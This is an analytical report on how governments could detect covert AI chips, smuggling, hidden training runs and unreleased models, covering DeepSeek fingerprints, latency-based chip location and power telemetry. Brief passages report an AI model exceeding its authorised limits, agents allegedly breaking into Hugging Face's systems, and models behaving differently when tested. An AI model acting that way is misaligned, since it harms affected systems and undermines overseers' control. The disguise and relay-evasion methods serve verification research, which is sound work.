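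A finished underwater site would be hard to detect. In most open coastal water, the sea would disperse the heat so well that the surface would warm by less than it does naturally, though the warming might be noticeable in a lake or sheltered bay. To pick up the hum of the site's electrical equipment, underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make a similar sound, so someone would still have to identify the source.

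The best time to find an underwater site is while people are building it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards that could make the capsules. This would not help with a site finished before monitoring began, although repair ships might still reveal it.

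Teague and colleagues argue convincingly that underwater sites are a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Technicians can walk into a mine or a factory, and deliveries there attract little attention, so governments should probably worry more about a data centre disguised as a factory than about one on the seabed. An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, and satellites may detect the digging, as they did at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, though it took a visit to establish that those tunnels were empty.

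### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also avoid needing a large site by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips each work on a different part of the data and exchange their results over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, studied this possibility because of a weakness in its own proposed treaty. The treaty, which also sets the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It bans linking smaller clusters to get around this rule, but an owner whose cluster was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

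MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. MIRI proposes also requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model comparable to the leading ones and forces the developer to use five times as many sites.

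MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and any of the technicians visiting them might talk. Inspectors who found one site might also be able to trace others. Satellites could not pick out the individual sites, so the argument depends on people and on an inventory of existing chips.

Others see distributed training as a growing problem for verification. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind research that cut the network capacity needed to train across several data centres by a factor of about 100. He says this further reduces the need for single vast sites. Baker and colleagues also warn that progress in decentralised training makes hidden computing harder to detect. MIRI accepts that such training is possible, so the disagreement is mainly about whether those involved could keep it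 secret.

The answer probably depends on the size of the training run. MIRI's argument is strong for a model meant to compete with the leading ones, since an operation with tens of thousands of sites would need a very large staff. It is much weaker for the smallest run that MIRI's treaty forbids. If slow connections halved the chips' efficiency, about 125 sites with 16 H100s each could still reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. A small, disciplined team might keep that many sites secret, and the best chance of finding them would be to notice that 2,000 chips were missing.

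## How claims about secret AI chips are tested

To notice that 2,000 chips are missing, someone has to know how many exist and who bought them. That is easier for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, so nearly every such chip first appears in some company's sales figures.

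### Counting the chips

Chip accounting starts with the number of chips in the world and subtracts those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips, traced 15.7 million of them to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Sales since then have raised the total.

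The 3.36 million untraced chips are roughly the most that could have a secret owner outside China. Anyone who alleges a secret stockpile of ten million chips therefore has to explain who made them. But the figure is too large to rule out a claim that some company secretly has 50,000, which is only 1.5% of the untraced chips.

Most untraced chips are probably not hidden. Many belong to companies too small to list separately, and others are still on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip once its maker has delivered it to the immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Installing the finished servers can take weeks or months more. In a hypothetical case where makers delivered 500,000 chips a month and each took two months to install, a million delivered chips would be waiting to be installed at any time.

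The totals are also estimates. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, and takes Huawei's from outside analysts. An error of 5% in the world total would be about a million chips, almost a third of the untraced ones. Some of that error would be in the figures for named owners, because Epoch AI estimates many of their holdings as shares of the total. Inspectors had the same difficulty with South Africa's uranium, where a small error in a large quantity could have hidden enough for a bomb.

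Epoch AI records who owns a chip, but not where it is or who uses it, so a well-known company could put its chips in an undeclared data centre without changing the count. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. If a Malaysian company buys a server and secretly sends it to Shenzhen, the accounts may still show it as the Malaysian company's. The total also leaves out unsold chips in Nvidia's own warehouses. The untraced remainder is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the number of chips with unknown first owners, but not on the number in undeclared data centres.

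### The claim of 6,000 times more computing power

A careless comparison can make a country appear to have hidden computing capacity. In April 2026 news sites reported that China's "hidden computing power" might be 6,000 times greater than people assumed. VPK.name, a Russian defence news site, credits the underlying figures to the South China Morning Post and the comparison to the website Interesting Engineering. The comparison divided the industry ministry's figure for China's capacity, 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), by the combined speed of the Chinese machines in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that those machines total about 0.3 exaflops.

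Both figures were public, but they measured different things. The Top500 ranks computers by how fast they solve a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic. It includes only machines whose owners submit a result, which Chinese owners have largely stopped doing. The ministry's figure also covers cloud services, ordinary data centres and AI chips. Chinese officials usually state AI capacity at 16-bit precision, and an H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64. If the ministry did so here, the difference in precision could explain a factor of about 15, and the remaining factor of 400 would come mostly from computers that were never on the list.

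At 16-bit precision, 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. The close match is partly luck, since the ministry and Epoch AI don't count the same machines, but it suggests that analysts had already counted most of the computing power that news reports called hidden.

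ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does, but warns against relying on the number of operations alone. Two collections of chips with the same theoretical speed can differ greatly in memory and in how fast the chips exchange data, and both affect how well the chips train a large model.

### What people have claimed about DeepSeek

The best-known claims about secret AI chips concern the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released its V3 model and said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang told CNBC that his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of the export controls. Wang ran Scale AI, an American company that supplied training data to DeepSeek's competitors. He offered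 no evidence and did not claim to have seen the chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules.

A week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It thought that only about 10,000 of these were H100s and that the rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The firm's founder had already published the figure of 50,000 Hoppers in November 2024. Wang may have been repeating that estimate but saying "H100s" instead of "Hoppers", although he could have had another source.

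DeepSeek's account and SemiAnalysis's estimate can both be true, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them. Nobody has publicly confirmed how many chips DeepSeek had in total. The claim of 50,000 H100s has had no support since SemiAnalysis corrected it, but the claim of 10,000 remains possible.

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* alleged more specifically that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand Blackwell chips. The United States does not let Nvidia sell these chips, the generation after Hopper, to China. According to The Decoder, the article's unnamed sources said the chips arrived lawfully at data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. They said dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false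 pretences and rebuilt them in China. The dealers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because they were easier to move. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the equipment had passed inspection by server companies before the dealers dismantled it.

Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centres" but followed up every report of smuggling. Its denial is weak evidence, because the alleged scheme was designed to get past the visits that Nvidia and its partners relied on. Seeing a working server during a visit doesn't show where it will be a month later. The claim also changed as other outlets repeated it. A year later, Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gave The Information's figure of "several thousand" as "about 2,000".

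On 23 February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. He said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An official at that level may have read intelligence that reporters have not, but he would not give his name or say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had its own evidence or had spoken to some of The Information's sources. Under the source-grading rules, they would have had to grade him F, which means that they could not judge his reliability.

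The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips from its model, so a model without traces would not have counted against his claim. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, and in November researchers found such traces in them.

### Fingerprints in model weights

The researchers belong to Unemployment Labs, a small non-profit led by Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI. Their report of 12 November 2026 covers models whose developers have published the weights. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* surveyed the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that few developers say what hardware they used. A method that can infer the hardware from the weights would therefore be valuable.

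DePue's method identifies a type of chip from how it arranges the random-looking numbers that developers fill a model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a single number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip divides the job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In a simplified example that Kasanmascheff relays, one worker's numbers land in positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but in positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40.

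Training overwrites most of these numbers. But a language model has entries for some words and symbols that never occur in its training data, and their starting values can survive in the published weights. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on values he had kept out of the search.

Six recent models matched Blackwell layouts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 and B300, which have 148 processing units. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro from Moonshot AI, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group matched the GB200 and GB300, which have 152. The method does not match every model to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue examined from five other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, still matched Hopper, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell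 trong sáu mô hình AI*.

### How reliable the fingerprints are

A search through six trillion possibilities will find some good matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best match found by luck should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

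Tests on real chips are easier to interpret. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of values in V4-Flash bit for bit, and changing the seed by one destroyed the match. An H100 reproduced none of them. With DeepSeek's older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested in Kimi K3.

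He then tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still have an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. Only the models trained on other hardware can be used to measure how often the method wrongly reports a Blackwell.

DePue found that one other chip, AMD's MI300X, could leave the same pattern. It has 304 processing units, and when he switched off all but 148 or 152 of them, it produced the Blackwell layouts. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values on which the two disagreed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not rule it out for the other five models, but a developer would have had to switch off about half of every chip for no obvious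 reason. The United States also restricts exports of these AMD chips to China, so this explanation would do little to clear the developers of using restricted hardware.

Outside checking is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha, New Runtime found that the public code omitted the data for V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Anyone with a rented B300 should be able to repeat the main test, so outside checking may soon improve.

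The fingerprint is also easy to remove. A developer could generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, or overwrite the unused entries before publishing the weights. DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the fingerprint or used different hardware, or training may have erased it. Now that developers know about the method, a missing fingerprint will be very weak evidence that a model's developer had no Blackwells.

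### From a chip's use to its location and legality

Reports about DeepSeek often treat three claims as one: that the company trained its model on Blackwell chips, that the chips were in China, and that somebody smuggled them there. In February, the official declined to say how DeepSeek got the chips. But after the official's statement, Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, commented on Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells".

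The fingerprint bears most directly on whether a developer used the chips, but it identifies only the chip that produced a model's starting values. The developer could then have trained the model on other chips. In a passage that The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes, the researchers wrote that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* nevertheless began by saying that the study had found that the models were trained on Blackwells. The inference is reasonable, because a developer would normally create the starting values on the machines it was about to use for training. But a later model can inherit its fingerprint from an earlier one. Moonshot built K3.1-Pro from K3, so their two matches are evidence of only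 one large training run.

DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much weaker. He thinks V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, but his full range is 250 to 4,500. The five largest runs together might have needed about 12,000. These figures assume that the same chips produced the starting values and did the training, and they depend on how efficiently the chips ran. The researchers say they are not confident in these estimates.

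The weights don't show where the chips were. Chinese companies can rent computing from data centres abroad, which did not appear to be illegal in itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The match for Kimi K3 makes it more likely that Moonshot used such chips, but it fits both allegations equally well and so doesn't help determine whether the chips were in China or Thailand.

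Proof that the chips were in China would be strong evidence that somebody had broken American export law, because Blackwells need a licence for export to China and The Vanguard USA says that no one has reported one for these companies. The person responsible might be a dealer, however, and the developer might not have known. Some arrangements outside China can also be unlawful. US Commerce Department guidance of May 2026 applies licensing rules to some exports to Chinese-owned companies wherever the companies are, so buying chips for a company's own site in Malaysia can require a licence even if renting them from a foreign owner does not.

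DePue's results are strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, which makes the reports of December 2025 and February 2026 more credible. The results provide no direct evidence for phantom data centres or for the site in Inner Mongolia. The fingerprint should barely change a view formed in January 2026 about whether DeepSeek was more likely to have smuggled its chips or rented them abroad.

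### What documents have shown

Documents are better evidence of where chips went. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reported in September, based on Chinese government records, that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the same price per chip, that would be about 450 chips. These records are good evidence that the routes exist but show very little about how many chips move along them.

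Prosecutors have alleged much larger operations. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. In an earlier case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports going back to October 2022. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a court may disagree, but defendants can challenge the evidence, whereas nobody could cross-examine the unnamed official who spoke about DeepSeek.

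Smugglers also forge the details that inspectors check. In 2025 Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a House committee that some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. This claim in his *Written Testimony* comes from an investigation by The Information. A serial number on a rack in Shanghai, like the one Bloomberg reporters traced to its assembler, is harder to dismiss as a forgery, because nobody would gain by making lawful equipment look smuggled.

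Trade statistics give a broader but less certain view. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers who gave Malaysian customs a false description or destination would produce such a gap, but so would differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third port. Also, not every server contains AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the figures are consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

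### Estimating the total

Epoch AI added up the evidence from indictments and press investigations and got a total of almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which also allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. More than half of the median is therefore an inference about chips that do not appear in any report. Some allowance is sensible because police rarely catch every smuggler, but its size is a judgement.

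Earlier estimates were even less certain. In June 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. It had found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Adding up listings can overstate the stock, because dealers may advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several dealers may advertise the same batch.

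The figures also change when they are repeated. Financial Express says Epoch AI found that more than two million chips entered China through deceptive schemes in 2024 and 2025. That is above the top of Epoch AI's April range, though the newspaper counts chips and Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents. Two million is close to what Epoch AI's estimates imply for all of China's computing capacity, so somebody may have confused the total with the smuggled part. The newspaper also quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware had reached China. The newspaper converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows one kilowatt per chip. An H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts when its share of the server and network is included, so the same power would supply one million.

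Investigators have not settled the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said its own enquiries had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. Large purchases by a little-known company are a good reason to investigate, but a company lawfully renting computing to foreign customers would also buy a lot of chips. Investigators would need to find the chips and see who was using them.

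### Checking where a chip is

Investigators usually reconstruct a chip's journey from payment and shipping records months or years later. Chips with verifiable locations would shorten that delay. Nvidia offers a service that reports the status of a customer's chips, but customers choose whether to use it and can disable the software. In December 2025, The Decoder relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell and later chips.

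A stronger check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 km from the server.

Honest answers do not all take the same time, because networks are sometimes busy. The server has to accept slow answers from honest chips, and a smuggler can exploit the extra time. He leaves a relay at the approved site and forwards the server's messages to the chip in China. Rajaraman and colleagues give a formula for how far away he can hide it:

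hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (slowest accepted time − fastest honest time) / 2

On an ordinary 5G mobile network, the difference in the paper's simulation was 39 milliseconds, which would hide a chip about 3,900 km away. The paper proposes building a radio into the chip's package and using a special low-delay 5G service. In the simulation, this cut the difference to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the server rejected every answer relayed from 300 km away. That should be precise enough to detect a chip's move from Malaysia to China, which are more than 1,500 km apart, but a move from northern Thailand might be missed because parts of it are only about 200 km from the Chinese border.

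The proposal also has to avoid false alarms. An honest chip would fail about one check in a thousand because of ordinary delays. After a failure, the chip would pause until it passed again, and the server would flag it only if it had failed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly flagged over 1,000 checks. With ten million chips, the server would wrongly flag about ten in the time each chip takes to complete 1,000 checks, few enough for inspectors to visit.

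So far this system exists only in simulation, with one chip on each network. It would need new chips with built-in radios and a private mobile network at every approved site, and it relies on nobody being able to open the chip package and tamper with it. It could not locate chips that companies have already sold.

It would also fail to detect remote use. If a Chinese developer rents a Blackwell in Malaysia, the chip is where it should be and passes every check. Finding out who is using it requires the data centre's customer records. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule that restricts chip shipments to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Financial Express. The rule also sets new requirements for overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

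## How undeclared training and unreleased models can be checked

Inspectors can know where a chip is and who rents it without knowing what it is doing. A declared data centre can be a good place to hide a training run, because its power use and cooling equipment already have an innocent explanation. The owner can say the chips are doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work for users. Inspectors need a way to test that claim, preferably without seeing the owner's models or the customers' data.

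### How training differs from ordinary use

During inference, the chips pass text through the model and produce a prediction. Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and in the update they make those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can slow training down to make it less conspicuous, but can't skip these steps.

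Training also leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. Each update to the model's weights mostly moves data in and out of memory and involves little arithmetic, so power use dips briefly.

Training also differs from answering users in its network traffic, because chips that train one large model together have to share their changes to it. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of changes is two terabytes, while a million words of answers take up only a few megabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this difference to prevent secret training. Inspectors could give each group of, say, 128 chips an outside connection fast enough to send answers but too slow to share changes to a model. They would have to lower the speed limit as developers of distributed training learn to share less data.

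### Detecting training from chip counters and power cables

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of these counters, read once a second, are enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a program to tell training from everything else.

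The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It worked almost perfectly on types of chip that were new to it. The counters barely slow the chips and reveal nothing about the model or its data.

Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, retrained the program on them and tried again. On kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, the program was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed with inside knowledge of the program. It detected only 43% to 87% of the training hidden by disguises designed with that knowledge.

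If the program finds no training, that result is much weaker evidence when the developer may have disguised it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip is secretly training a model. If the developer has made no effort to hide the training, a negative result lowers the probability to about 1%. If the developer has disguised the training in a way that the program detects only 43% of the time, a negative result lowers it to 37%.

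Large training runs may be harder to disguise than small ones. The program detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, because traffic between the chips provided additional evidence. But the largest of these runs used eight chips, and nobody knows whether the result holds for thousands.

False alarms would be common in a large data centre, but inspectors could allow for them. If 10,000 chips were all running inference, the program would wrongly flag about 306 of them at any moment. If 1,000 of those chips were openly training instead, it would flag about 1,264, so inspectors could learn more from the total than from any single alarm. This works only if the errors are scattered, and a customer's unusual but lawful job might cause errors on every chip that customer rents.

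The most serious weakness is that the owner of a data centre controls the software that reads the counters. The owner could report false numbers or replay readings from an earlier, legitimate job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. This is less of a problem for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because customers don't control the machine's basic software.

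Inspectors can measure the power themselves instead of relying on the counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

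They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested each disguise with a program trained on the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48% to 88% under the most difficult one. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during the update raised that to at least 98%. They wrote the rule for this disguise, so a developer who knew about it might find a way round it.

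The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A 90-day run would then take about 125 to 290 days, giving inspectors and informants more time to notice it.

A sensor on the cable is harder to fool than a counter because the owner would have to change what the chip does. But inspectors would need access to the building, probably all the time, and a way to stop anyone from tampering with the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip. Their method is promising for a treaty that already allows inspectors into data centres, but it can't help a government that has only a second-hand report and no right to enter.

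Neither method identifies the model. A program that detects training can't distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one, so inspectors still need to compare what they detect with what the owner has declared.

### Re-running part of the declared work

Inspectors can repeat parts of a training run that its owner has declared. Yonadav Shavit described a version of this idea in a 2023 paper on monitoring the computing used for large training runs.

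1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and keeps the code and data used in between. He also gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records, so that he can't change them later without the inspectors noticing.
2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. For each one, they load the weights saved at the start, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that they get the weights saved at the end.

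The inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. If a developer has falsified a share f of the intervals and they check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If a developer has falsified 5% of the intervals in its record of a training run, checking 60 intervals at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, whether the run has 1,000 intervals or 10,000.

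This confirms that the declared work took place, but the owner may also have done other work. To check for this, inspectors can use "compute accounting", in which they estimate how much computing the chips could have done and subtract the work they have verified. If they can account for 95% of the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that 10,000 H100s can perform in 90 days, the other 5% is about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is enough for a training run that exceeds a treaty limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but not a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>.

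The owner can cheat by overstating how much chip time an honest job needed and using the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to estimate how efficiently each job should run and compare the estimate with sensor readings from the data centre. The owner might also declare code or data designed to pass the check while hiding the real work. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit.

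Inspectors also need computers that both they and the developer trust. A developer won't hand over its weights and code to be run on computers it doesn't trust, and inspectors won't trust computers that the developer controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

Researchers have worked on parts of such a system since Shavit's proposal. In 2023 he and two colleagues developed tools to check what data a developer had used to train a model, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks the tools need more research before anyone can rely on them. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed trusted computers, tamper-proof server enclosures and tests for deceptive code among the unsolved problems. They expected that owners could get round the technical checks until researchers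 made substantial progress. Compute accounting is a reasonable plan for a future agreement, but a government could not use it to determine whether a report it receives today is true.

### What inspectors can learn about a model stockpile

A training run occupies chips for months, but the finished model can be stored on a small drive indefinitely, and inspectors can't rule out further copies by searching. They can still put an upper bound on what a company could have trained and how widely it could be using the result.

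A company can't have trained more models than its chips had time for. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, enough for at most 12 models that took 10<sup>26</sup> each. If inspectors can account for 90% of that computing, the rest would be enough for only one. The calculation doesn't cover models that the company copied, bought or stole. A company can also adapt an existing model with far less computing than training the original took, so the limit is much firmer for new large models than for adapted ones.

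Running the model is easier to hide if the company needs only a few copies. Thirteen H100 chips, too few for a satellite to find, have enough memory to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each (about one terabyte). Producing 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each of 100,000 users would take about 10,000 H100s if a trillion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, or about 1,000 if it used only a tenth of them at a time. Inspectors who monitor large data centres could therefore detect mass use of a hidden model, but could easily miss a small team using it for research.

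Small experiments are also hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He suggests looking instead for the results of such experiments in large training runs, where a secret project will probably want to use its discoveries. If that run uses monitored chips, inspectors can review the code for methods that nobody has published or declared.

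### What outputs and disclosure reveal

A model's outputs can show that it exists. In early October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. The manuscripts were good evidence that OpenAI had a model capable of advanced mathematics, but they did not show how large it was, how many copies there were or what else OpenAI used it for. A company that wanted to hide such a model could keep the papers secret or publish them under its employees' names.

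The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company can keep the weights of a shelved model and use it internally, so an analyst who counted only released models would have missed both possibilities.

In November OpenAI agreed to let some outside assessors test unreleased models. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't name it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the assessment will include GPT-6.1 Astra or the mathematics model.

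A sudden improvement in a company's public models may also be a sign of a hidden model, because the company may have used a better, unreleased model to help train them. But Scher points out that researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well from the computing and data used to train it. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. An unexplained improvement is therefore a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of a hidden model.

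The law can require companies to disclose more. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the federal government. Tying the duty to training was useful because it could cover models that were never released. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require AI developers to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most advanced models. If a company leaves a model out of its records, an auditor will need other evidence to detect it, such as records of chip use or conversations with staff.

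Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that auditors can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These are only allegations, but a judge can order a company to produce internal documents, and its employees can face prosecution for lying under oath.

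### What employees can reveal

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find a covert AI project. Large projects are especially easy to expose because so many people know about them. If each employee has a 0.3% chance of reporting the project in a given year, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 employees will report it that year. With 50 employees, the chance is only 14%, and a government could lower it further by choosing those employees for their loyalty.

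This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. Fewer people would then need to know about a hidden project, and chip records would become more important.

Rewards and protection can make people more willing to speak. Scher's template is a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also lets people report anonymously and protects them from retaliation.

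Another advantage of paying informants out of collected penalties is that someone who makes up a story is unlikely to get any money. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That may be the only way to persuade someone in a dictatorship to talk, but granting asylum before anyone has checked the informant's story would create the same temptation to lie that Curveball faced. A government could protect an informant from immediate danger while making any further reward depend on what investigators find.

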